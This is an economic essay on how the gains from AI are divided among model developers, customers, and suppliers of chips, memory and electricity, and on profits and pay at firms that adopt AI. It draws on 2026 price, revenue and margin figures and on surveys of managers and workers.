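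The fall in token prices also understates what customers have gained, because models keep improving. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of output as good as that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. That is a drop of about three quarters every six months, while Ramp's effective price fell by only 41 per cent between March and September 2026. If the price of a given level of quality has kept falling at the earlier rate, businesses have taken part of the gain as better models and part as lower prices.

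Falling prices don't necessarily hurt developers, whose own costs per token are falling too. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) analysed a market in which one developer sells to two competing firms, which adapt its model and sell products built on it. In their analysis, as computing gets cheaper, the developer's profit and the consumers' gain both rise, while the two firms' profits may fall. But the analysis includes only one developer, whereas actual developers compete with each other.

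### How much a better model can earn

As with seed, the most a supplier can charge depends on the customer's next best option. For AI, that is often an open-weight model, which its developer publishes so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* describes these models as only a few months behind the best.

Suppose the best model does a job worth $1 to a customer, and an open model does a rougher version worth 80 cents and costs 10 cents to run. The customer gains 70 cents from the open model, so nobody can charge more than 30 cents for the better one. If a newer open model does a version worth 95 cents at the same running cost, the limit drops to 15 cents. To keep charging 30 cents, the leading developer has to make its own model worth 15 cents more to the customer.

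Few businesses have switched to open models. In Ramp's September figures, only 6.4 per cent of firms that pay for AI used the platforms through which most would reach them. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that cheaper Chinese models had not visibly hurt OpenAI or Anthropic, and gave this as a reason why broad price cuts hadn't come. The cuts came soon afterwards, while open models were still little used. An alternative can hold a price down without winning many customers, as when KPMG threatened to change auditors, but OpenAI and Anthropic were probably more immediate threats to each other.

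In October, 44.8 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's index paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 56.8 per cent paid for AI of any kind. At least 28.6 per cent must have paid both companies, which is half of those that bought AI. Those firms can move work from one to the other without finding a new supplier. SpaceXAI's share rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent in a month, and Kharazian expects a third strong competitor to push prices down further.

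Anthropic still charges more. In early September its customers paid 90 cents per million tokens, while OpenAI's paid 48. Based on Roytburg's percentages, Anthropic's price was about 50 per cent higher than OpenAI's at the start of August and nearly 90 per cent higher five weeks later. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that buyers care about the cost of a finished task, which is the cost of the tokens for each attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts. If each attempt uses a million tokens, a model at 48 cents that needs two attempts costs 96 cents, while a model at 90 cents that succeeds the first time costs 90. The price gap could also arise because Anthropic's customers choose its more expensive models more often.

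Businesses seem willing to pay only so much for quality. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in the summer, Ramp called it the best model on the market. A month later it made up 6 per cent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of their spending, so they paid about twice as much per token for it as for Anthropic's other models. Ramp concluded that the extra performance wasn't worth the price. But one month is a short trial, and the expensive models' share of spending rose from 67.7 to 69.5 per cent in October, according to Kharazian's later figures.

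Developers can also keep their models' strongest abilities off the open market. Forkast describes restricted programmes, for work such as advanced cyber security, that charge premium rates while everyday models get cheaper. Restricting access could protect prices for longer than a lead in quality that every customer can compare, but Forkast estimates that such work makes up only about 5 per cent of business use.

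### Whether usage grows fast enough

After a 41 per cent price cut, customers have to buy 69 per cent more tokens to keep revenue the same. Mills reports that analysts at the trading firm Citadel Securities found that cheaper tokens raised both usage and total spending.

Ramp's October figures are less encouraging for developers. Customers' AI spending rose by 1.65 per cent while the price fell by about 21 per cent, so developers served nearly 30 per cent more tokens for almost the same money. If the lower price caused all of that growth, the elasticity of demand was about 1. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, so the immediate response to price was probably weaker. The response could be stronger over several years, because firms need time to find new uses.

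One per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. The median firm in this group spent $10,200 per employee in October, compared with $16.32 at the median firm overall. The group's spending fell by almost 10 per cent in August, which Ramp thought might be partly due to holidays, but it has since more than recovered.

The gap between $16 and $10,200 leaves a lot of room for growth if ordinary firms ever use AI as software companies do. Engineering teams still account for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer service's share rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October, but Kharazian expects this work to run mostly on cheap, fast models.

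Usage would also grow faster if AI could work without supervision. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) looks for evidence of this in weekend usage, since agents running on their own would use tokens on Saturdays too. Business token use falls sharply at the weekend, as card spending does, and the weekend share isn't rising. For now, the number of tokens a firm buys depends on how much work its staff can direct.

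### Revenue and losses

Anthropic now earns considerably more than OpenAI and loses far less. Its revenue for July to September 2026 was $16.95 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and most of it came from charges for tokens. OpenAI's revenue for the same months was about $10 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

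| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.95 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | nearly 50% | about 46% |
| Adjusted operating result | –$10.9 billion | about +$1.8 billion |
| Operating result including staff shares | about –$13.5 billion | –$0.57 billion |

The adjusted figures leave out the shares that the companies give their staff. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that these came to $2.6 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI's adjusted margin improved from –150 to –109 per cent, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, down from $2.50 the quarter before. The Anthropic figure uses the 11 per cent adjusted margin quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's application to sell shares to the public.

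AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a much larger net loss for Anthropic, $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that is a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the recorded cost of the notes rose with the company's value.

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, would be a better guide to what each sale earns. The nearest figure for Anthropic compares its revenue with its computing costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in $11.6 billion from April to June and spent $5.6 billion on computing, which left 52 per cent of revenue. In late 2025 it was taking in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating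 loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the third-quarter loss to computing capacity rented at short notice, so part of what customers paid went straight to Anthropic's suppliers.

An AI developer can profit on each sale and still report an operating loss, because it spends heavily on training the next model. A seed company could treat such research as an investment and earn income from the patent for years. If an AI developer stopped training, open models would match its own within months, so much of this spending is a cost of staying in business. Developers are themselves on something like Cochrane's treadmill, and for now investors are funding the training.

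Investors evidently expect AI developers to earn far more than they do now. Tully reported in October that investors were likely to value Anthropic at $1.8 to $2 trillion. By the formula used earlier for land, a $2 trillion price requires about $60 billion in annual profit if buyers want a 5 per cent return and expect profits to grow by 2 per cent a year for ever. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the first half of 2026 was $1.62 billion. The price makes sense only if developers keep a much larger share of the surplus than they do now, or if the surplus becomes many times larger.

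### What users gain beyond what they pay

Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to consumers and what they pay for it. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an early estimate by economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that Americans' consumer surplus from generative AI was $97 billion in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year.

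*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates the gain to American users of AI at $116 billion a year in July 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026. For the second estimate, the researchers asked roughly 1,900 users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum of money, chosen at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user, $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion.

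Half of users would have given up AI for about $11 a month. If everyone valued it at that median, the total would be only $16 billion, so the estimate depends on a minority who value AI very highly. Twelve per cent refused even $500. Counting each of them at $500, the study's cap, adds $60 to the average, nearly half of it. If the survey offered each amount equally often, about 270 people saw the $500 offer and about 33 refused it. The cap could make the estimate too low, since a programmer might well want thousands. But the offers were hypothetical, and some people who refused $500 might accept it if the money were real.

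The sample may also lean towards enthusiasts. A quarter of respondents said they had a paid subscription. Since 56 per cent of adults use generative AI, that would be about 14 per cent of all adults, nearly five times the share Egan and colleagues found in card payments. Some respondents probably meant a plan their employer pays for, and the card data don't cover every provider, but an opt-in online survey is also likely to attract heavy users, who value AI more. Almost half of respondents use AI at work, so some of the value they reported may belong to their employers or their employers' customers.

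Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their estimate with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025, a figure that is already out of date. Businesses now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, so its consumer sales are below $20 billion a year. If consumers still account for a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, they add about $14 billion. Even if consumer revenue were $34 billion and all of it counted as the developers' gain, users would still receive about five sixths of the total gain. The economist William Nordhaus, in 2004 work that the study cites, found that innovators captured only about 3 per cent of the social returns from major technological advances in the later twentieth century.

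Survey respondents considered giving up every AI tool at once, but no developer can charge for access to all of them. If OpenAI raised its price to $124.50 a month, its customers would compare ChatGPT with Claude, Gemini and the free versions, and most would pay only for what it offers beyond those alternatives.

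## Chips, memory, data centres and electricity

AI developers find it hard to keep the surplus because their customers can switch to another developer, but all developers depend on the same few suppliers of chips, data centres and electricity. Those suppliers could gain as Levins's landlords did if nobody can quickly produce more of what they sell.

### Where a dollar of AI spending goes

Anthropic spent about 48 cents of each dollar it took in from April to June 2026 on computing. Much of that money goes to cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which rent out the machines in their data centres. Amazon's cloud business kept about 35 cents of each dollar of its 2025 sales as operating profit, which is profit before interest and tax.

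The cloud company's largest expense is usually the chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the processors that run AI, told investors in 2025 that a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. Nvidia pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to make its chips and buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. In the three months to October 2026, Nvidia earned an operating profit of $77.5 billion on sales of $115.8 billion, or 67 cents of each dollar. Another 25 cents went on the cost of the products, including what its suppliers charged.

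These margins give a rough idea of what happens to $100 that a customer pays an AI developer, if the cloud company spends three fifths of its costs on Nvidia's systems:

| | Receives | Keeps as operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | $48 | $17 |
| Nvidia | $19 | $13 |
| TSMC, memory makers and Nvidia's other suppliers | $5 | at most $4 |

The split varies by developer. Anthropic runs part of its work on processors that Google and Amazon design, and on those machines the cloud company also keeps the chip designer's profit. In either case, the largest profits go to companies whose assets are not in fixed supply the way land is.

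### Margins before and during the boom

Operating profit has risen as a share of sales at all four big chip and memory suppliers. Nvidia's and Micron's financial years don't match the calendar year, so the columns line up only approximately.

| | 2021 | 2023 | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 37% | 54% | 63% | 67% |
| TSMC | 41% | 43% | 51% | 59% |
| SK Hynix | 29% | –24% | 47% | 80% |
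| Micron | 23% | –37% | 32% | 81% |

The latest TSMC figure comes from 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The SK Hynix figure comes from Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Both recent Micron figures come from 박 (2026), *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, on the Korean site iNews24. Amazon's cloud margin rose much less over a similar period, from about 30 per cent in 2021 to 35 per cent in 2025.

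Nvidia's margin had already jumped by 2023, while the memory makers were losing money on almost everything they sold. Even in September 2025, Micron's *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025) forecast a gross margin just above 50 per cent, and a year later the margin was 87 per cent.

Micron's quarterly sales rose by $42.9 billion in that time and its costs by $2.8 billion, so 93 cents of every extra dollar of sales became profit. The figure was about 90 cents at SK Hynix and 71 cents at Nvidia. Most of the increase in the memory makers' sales must have come from higher prices, because their costs would have risen much more if they had mainly been selling more memory.

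### Why ordinary memory became expensive

An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips mounted close to the processor. The companies that make it also make the ordinary memory in phones and laptops, and making more of one leaves less factory space for the other. When AI companies bid for that space, the price of both goes up, just as higher corn prices raise the rent on fields that could also grow soybeans.

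Micron earns a higher operating margin on memory for phones and personal computers than on the memory it sells to cloud companies. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that the margin on phone and PC memory rose from 29 to 88 per cent in a year. The margin on cloud memory rose from 48 to 76 per cent. The phone and PC unit was the only one that shipped less memory in the latest quarter.

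Micron's unit that serves phone and computer makers had sales of $13.1 billion. At the same costs and last year's margin, that memory would have sold for a little over $2 billion. Phone and computer makers, and eventually their customers, paid the other $11 billion or so because of demand from data centres for the same factory capacity. None of that money comes out of the surplus that AI creates, so memory makers' profits overstate their share of that surplus.

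Nvidia's accounts also support this. Its entire cost of sales for the quarter was about $29 billion, while SK Hynix and Micron together sold about $133 billion of memory. Most of the two memory makers' income must therefore have come from other buyers, though these include cloud companies that buy memory for their own AI machines.

### Rent that new factories remove

Marshall called profits like these quasi-rents, meaning income from a machine or factory whose supply is fixed for now but can grow later. An existing memory plant will keep running at any price that covers its materials and labour, so nearly everything above that is rent in the short run. But high prices also give its owner and rivals a reason to build another plant, whereas high prices for Iowa corn land can't increase the amount of land in Iowa.

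An asset's value depends heavily on how long the extra income lasts. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, an extra $10 a year is worth $200 to a landowner who receives it for ever, but only about $35 to a factory owner who receives it for four years.

Memory makers have been through this several times. SK Hynix's operating margin fell from 52 per cent in 2018 to 10 per cent in 2019, after supply caught up with demand. The cloud market went through a smaller version. Renting one of Nvidia's H100 processors cost as much as $8 an hour in 2023, but by the autumn of 2024 several resale markets were offering them for less than $2. The scarcity has since partly returned, as shown by Anthropic having to spend so heavily on capacity at short notice.

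SK Hynix expects the current memory shortage to last through 2030 because each generation of memory is harder to make and new plants take a long time to build (杨, 2026, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*). Both reasons are true, but the company is asking customers to sign five-year contracts, so it has an interest in their believing the shortage will last.

Meanwhile, SK Hynix is adding capacity. 박 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'* that the company will have its M15X plant at full capacity by the end of 2026 and will open the first phase of another, at Yongin, in 2027. It will also spend far more on new capacity in 2027 than in 2026. If its competitors do the same, there is little reason to expect this cycle to end differently from the last one, though it may well take longer.

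Contracts could slow the fall. Fourteen large customers have signed long-term agreements for more than half of SK Hynix's output in 2027 and 2028, at prices that can move only within an agreed range. If the market price falls below that range in 2028, the company will still receive at least the minimum agreed price on those sales, provided the customers honour the contracts.

### Nvidia's rivals use the same factories

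Nvidia's position depends on its designs and on the software that developers have written for them. Rivals cannot copy either quickly, but Google, Amazon and AMD have their own AI processors, which limit what Nvidia can charge.

Some of Nvidia's largest customers may already be relying on it less. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) puts sales to the largest cloud companies at $60.1 billion and other data centre sales at $47.5 billion. The other sales grew by 195 per cent in a year, which implies that sales to the largest cloud companies grew by about 70 per cent. Most of the companies that design their own chips are in this slower-growing group, but the group was already buying much more a year earlier, so its purchases would probably have grown more slowly anyway.

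Computing is getting cheaper for buyers even though Nvidia's margin has held up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Nvidia's data centre sales grew about 2.1-fold in the latest year. If the rest of the industry charged similar prices, a unit of computing cost buyers perhaps a sixth less than a year earlier. The comparison is loose because Epoch's figures also cover other chip designers and stop in mid-2026.

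More competition among chip designers would not necessarily bring the whole gain to their customers. Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely on TSMC for their most advanced chips and on the same three companies for high-bandwidth memory. If designers cut their margins to win business, they will sell more chips and compete harder for factory space, and some of Nvidia's profit will move to its suppliers.

Nvidia has been reserving capacity with its suppliers. Its commitments to them rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, and the new total equals more than three years of purchases at the current rate. These commitments make it harder for rivals to expand, but they would leave Nvidia with a very large bill if demand for AI weakened.

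TSMC has few competitors in making the most advanced chips, yet its margin has risen much less than the memory makers'. S&P Global (2026) noted in July that TSMC's average prices had come in below expectations. The company may be giving up some profit now to keep customers for decades. It is also adding capacity, and has raised its 2026 investment plans to between $60 billion and $64 billion, mainly for its newest chips and for advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory together.

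Margins may have stopped rising. TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 points from the previous quarter, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to growing output of its newest chips. Micron expects a small drop, and Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 per cent to between 71 and 72 per cent. New products often cost more to make at first, and Nvidia has just begun shipping one, so the declines could easily be temporary. Higher memory prices may also explain some of Nvidia's expected decline.

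### Electricity and connected sites

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. A data centre that draws a gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, which comes to roughly $525 million at $60 a megawatt-hour. The building and its machines cost around $10 billion a year if the owner spreads the price over five years. But a data centre without power earns nothing, so Hicks's condition holds and the small share helps the electricity supplier. An operator would pay several times the usual price for power rather than leave its chips idle.

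The effect is easiest to see in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, including the data centres of northern Virginia. PJM holds auctions that pay power stations to be available in a future year. The price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024, and $269.92 for the following year. The next two auctions reached a price cap, at $329.17 and then, in December 2025, $333.44. PJM estimated that the December price would have been about $530 without the cap. That auction secured 6.6 gigawatts less than its target.

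For a gigawatt data centre, the increase adds about $110 million a year, or roughly 1 per cent of its costs. It matters far more to everyone else on the grid, because they all pay the higher price. The total bill rose from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion, and PJM's independent market monitor blamed data centres for much of the rise. The owners of existing power stations collect most of the money without building anything. Households pay a good part of it, just as laptop buyers now pay more for memory.

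High prices should eventually bring new power stations, but those stations also need connecting to the grid. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically waited about five years after asking for a connection, compared with less than two years in 2008. Data centres need connections too, and in 2024 the utility Dominion warned that large new ones in northern Virginia might wait up to seven years.

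The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook lists these delays among the main limits on growth. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly twice as much as now. Shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment also limit growth. In Texas, northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the grid can currently supply, and the agency doesn't expect them to build them all.

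Anyone who already has a large grid connection therefore owns something valuable. Core Scientific, an American bitcoin miner, came out of bankruptcy in January 2024 with several sites that drew a lot of power. That June, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, offered about $1 billion for Core Scientific. In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to pay about $9 billion in its own shares, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal because they thought the price was too low.

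The sites explain only part of the increase. In the meantime Core Scientific had signed long contracts to host CoreWeave's machines, and CoreWeave's own shares had soared. Still, Core Scientific gained for much the same reason as a Minnesota landowner does when corn suddenly costs less to grow, because it already owned land that other people came to want.

The owner of a grid-connected site can charge only so much, because a data centre can generate its own power. xAI ran gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis while it waited for a larger grid connection. Turbines are scarce too, but each one delivered lowers the premium on a grid connection.

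### How long more supply takes

The inputs differ mostly in how long it takes to produce more of them. The times given are approximate because they depend on the country and on who is building.

| Input | Time to add a lot more | Who gains until then |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip designs | 1–3 years for an established designer | Nvidia |
| Data centre buildings | 2–3 years | Cloud companies |
| Memory | 2–4 years | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung |
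| The most advanced chips | 3–5 years, at very few companies | TSMC |
| Power lines and large grid connections | 4–8 years | Owners of power stations and connected sites |

Memory, in the middle of the table, has the highest margins, but factories can expand its output within a few years. Sites and grid connections look most like Cochrane's land, although the land under a data centre is seldom scarce. They take a small share of AI spending, and a government could remove much of their advantage by allowing power lines to be built faster.

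Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and projects slower growth after that. Memory prices soared over the same period, so demand must have grown even faster than supply. The shortage could end if manufacturers build more factories or if enthusiasm for AI fades.

Investors seem to have become less sure about the second. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political opposition to data centres. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell about 13 per cent after its record results, though an accounting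 investigation and a change of leadership may have contributed.

A fall of that size doesn't require anyone's profits to collapse. If a company's whole value came from extra profit during the shortage, then at an interest rate of 5 per cent, cutting the shortage's expected length from seven years to five would lower that value by a quarter. Weaker demand would hurt the suppliers more than new competition alone, because the plants they have already started would still open. The suppliers would then be selling into a market like that of 2023, when Micron lost 37 cents on every dollar of sales.

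## Profits and pay in firms that use AI

Chip and memory makers' profits come from what users of AI pay. It is harder to tell whether those users have higher profits, or their workers higher pay, after that cost. India's outsourcing firms passed most of the saving from AI on to their clients, but they sell unusually similar services. Evidence from the wider economy covers far more firms, though much of it is managers' opinions about what AI has done for their firms.

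### Computers and profits

Economists faced the same problem with computers around 1990, when large companies were spending heavily on them and few could show higher profits. Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1994), in *The Three Faces of IT Value*, argued that people were confusing three questions: whether computers let firms produce more, whether they made firms more profitable, and whether customers gained. They tried to answer all three with one dataset covering 367 large American companies from 1988 to 1992.

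| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did firms produce more? | Extra output from an extra dollar of computers | About 87 cents a year |
| Did firms earn more? | Return on assets, return on equity, return to shareholders | No measurable gain |
| Did customers gain? | Value of the fall in computer prices | $4.1 billion in 1990 |

The researchers compared the output of companies with different amounts of computers, other equipment and labour. A company with 1 per cent more computers produced about 0.03 per cent more. Because computers were worth only about 3.5 per cent of a year's output, an extra dollar of computers went with 87 cents more output a year, compared with 9 cents for a dollar of other equipment and buildings. Computers go out of date quickly, but they would have paid for themselves even if owning them cost a third of their value each year.

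But companies with more computers had no better return on assets (profit divided by everything the company owns) or return on equity (profit divided by the shareholders' stake). Their shareholders did slightly worse in only one of the five years. Hitt and Brynjolfsson's explanation was similar to Cochrane's argument. An input that every rival can buy may be very productive and still earn none of them extra profit, because newcomers can buy it too and undercut anyone who charges more. They pointed to banks, where cash machines and similar systems had created a lot of value but also brought in competitors and lowered prices.

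The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. Hitt and Brynjolfsson calculated that the productivity gain should have added about 0.7 percentage points to return on assets, which averaged 7.2 per cent. This increase is smaller than their test's margin of error, so companies could have kept the whole gain without the test detecting it. The $4.1 billion estimate of customers' gain measures what cheaper computers were worth to the companies that bought them, and it counts as a gain for customers only if competition made those companies pass it on. Like Griliches's estimate for hybrid corn, it measures the size of the surplus fairly well but rests on an assumption about who received it.

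Hitt and Brynjolfsson reached the same conclusions in the published article, *Productivity, Business Profitability, and Consumer Surplus* (1996). *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* applied similar methods to the whole country and estimated the net value of information technology at $50 billion to $70 billion in 1987.

Nordhaus's 2004 estimate that innovators kept only about 2.2 per cent of the gains from new technology is consistent with this. It is a little lower than the figure Brynjolfsson and Collis quote. Suppliers of engineered corn and soybean seed took a much larger share, 56 per cent, but they still had patents. A company can do very well for a few years and still end up with a small share of the whole gain. Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year for ever, and the innovator takes $50 in the first year and a fifth less each year after that. By the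 formula used earlier for land, at an interest rate of 5 per cent, the whole gain is worth $2,000 and the innovator's share is worth $200, or 10 per cent. If the innovator takes $11 in the first year, the share falls to 2.2 per cent.

### What managers report about AI

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a May and June survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries by the consulting firm McKinsey. Only 37 per cent credited AI with any of their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025, although the share of AI-using organisations that had moved beyond trials rose from 38 to 44 per cent. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. About 6 per cent worked for what McKinsey calls high performers, organisations that attribute at least 5 per cent of their operating profit to AI and describe its value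 as significant.

The figure stayed at 37 per cent during a year in which AI adoption spread. Cochrane's treadmill would explain this if competition took away savings as fast as firms made them, but it could also be that most firms hadn't yet learned to use AI well. Many respondents who saw no effect on company profits did report savings in particular departments, such as supply chains and customer service, which is consistent with both explanations.

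It is also hard for a manager to tell whether AI has contributed to profit. In the $10 example, once the price of the crop has fallen to $8, a farmer with the new tool makes no profit, but without it he would lose $2 a bushel. He could fairly say either that the tool has contributed to his profit or that it hasn't. To answer correctly, a manager has to know what the firm would have earned if its rivals had adopted AI and it had not, and few managers can know that.

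People also misjudge what AI does for their own work. Imas's running review of the research, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, describes a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the mistaken belief is still a good reason to be wary of the 80 per cent. Forecasts have been unreliable too, as 32 per cent of respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and in 2026 only 14 per cent said it had. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, but that interest is unlikely to have led it to publish a low figure for profits.

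Imas summarises two other large surveys from 2026. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues questioned nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues estimated from data on more than 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024 that AI raised output per worker by 4 per cent on average. They also found that firms using AI paid their workers more.

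Both results can be right, since a manager could overlook a 4 per cent gain spread over several years. The European estimate is better evidence that a surplus exists, because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of what AI did. It still doesn't show how much of the 4 per cent was left for owners after higher pay and the cost of the tools.

### Dividing the extra output

Makridis and Johnston have tried to estimate how workers and firms in the United States split the gains from AI. In ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, they describe comparing industries within states from 2017 to 2024. The oil industry in Texas, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers from Oklahoma's, so AI could do more of the work in one than in the other. They found that industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI (a typical gap between industries) produced about 10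 per cent more by 2024. Those industries employed 3.9 per cent more people and paid 4.8 per cent more in total wages.

Wages are about 60 per cent of output. In an industry that starts with $100 of output and $60 of wages, output rises by $10 and wages by $2.88, so workers receive about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. Makridis and Johnston treat the other 71 cents as profit.

That probably overstates the firms' share. Part of the 71 cents has to pay for computers, software and offices. The calculation also assumes that prices don't change, so customers gain nothing. If the industry's prices fell by 3 per cent, its sales would rise by $6.70 instead of $10, with $2.88 going to workers and $3.82 to the firms. Customers would gain the other $3.30 through lower prices, which is nearly half of what the firms appeared to keep.

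The timing also makes it less certain that AI caused the gains. They began in 2021, before ChatGPT. Makridis and Johnston attribute them to earlier business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, but few firms used such tools in 2021. The method removes anything that affected a whole state or industry, but firms with many office workers may have coped better with the pandemic than others in the same industry. The 29 cents is the best available estimate of the workers' share, though a rough one. Makridis and Johnston leave open whether competition will eventually remove the firms' share.

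### Advantages that rivals can't buy

The main counterargument to the treadmill argument is that firms still differ after they adopt the same tool. In 1986 the economist David Teece argued that when an innovation is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the other things needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution or a trusted brand. An insurer with thirty years of claims records can get more from an AI model than a new insurer can, even if both pay the same price per token. Like land in farming, those records are a scarce complement, but the insurer already owns them and pays no rent.

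The earlier evidence for this comes from firms that built their own AI. Tania Babina and colleagues reported in 2024 that American companies that invested in AI during the 2010s grew faster and became more valuable, with the growth concentrated among those that were already large. These companies had to hire scarce specialists and train models on their own data, so a rival couldn't catch up by buying a subscription. The result supports Teece's argument about data and staff, but is less informative about a chatbot that everyone can buy.

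Companies can also profit from data by using it to make decisions. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Kim (2011), in *Strength in Numbers*, studied 179 large companies and found that those that based decisions on data and analysis produced 5 to 6 per cent more than their other investments would predict. Unlike the earlier work on computers, they also found a link between this practice and both return on equity and market value. If a company with sales of $1 billion and a profit of $100 million produced 5 per cent more from the same inputs and sold it at the same price, its profit would rise by half.

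The two results on profit are compatible if the advantage comes from how a firm is organised rather than from the machines. Any company could buy computers, but reorganising around them was slow and difficult. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Beyond Computation*, concluded that such organisational investments largely determine what computers are worth to a firm. The same may be true of AI. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three quarters of the high performers had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. But there were only 92 high performers, and a company already doing well can more easily afford to reorganise.

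A trial in Kenya gives cleaner evidence, because the researchers decided who got the tool. As Imas describes it, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the rest an ordinary business guide. After five months, the adviser had made no significant difference to average revenue or profit. Businesses that were doing well at the start improved by about 15 per cent, while weaker ones did 8 to 10 per cent worse. The owners' judgment about which advice to follow seems to explain the lack of an average gain better than competition, which is an unlikely cause because most of their competitors presumably had no such adviser.

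Large firms might also stay ahead because smaller ones are slower to adopt AI. In McKinsey's survey, 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were using AI agents beyond trials, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. That looks like the early stage of Cochrane's cycle, when the first adopters still sell at the old price.

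Slow adoption by the rest also affects pay. *AI's impact depends on which firms adopt it*, by an economist at London Business School, argues that an industry's least productive firms set its wage floor. When those firms adopt better technology they can pay more, and other firms have to raise pay to keep their staff. When only the leading firms adopt it, they pull further ahead and keep more of their income as profit. Late adoption mattered in farming because it lowered the crop price, but it matters here because workers benefit from being able to leave only if another employer can afford to pay them more.

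An advantage from adopting AI early disappears once other firms adopt it, but an advantage from data or reputation remains. The surveys can't yet show which kind of advantage firms have, because smaller firms haven't caught up in adopting AI.

### Pay in Denmark

The most detailed evidence on pay comes from Denmark, where researchers can match survey answers with tax records. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, software development, teaching and customer support.

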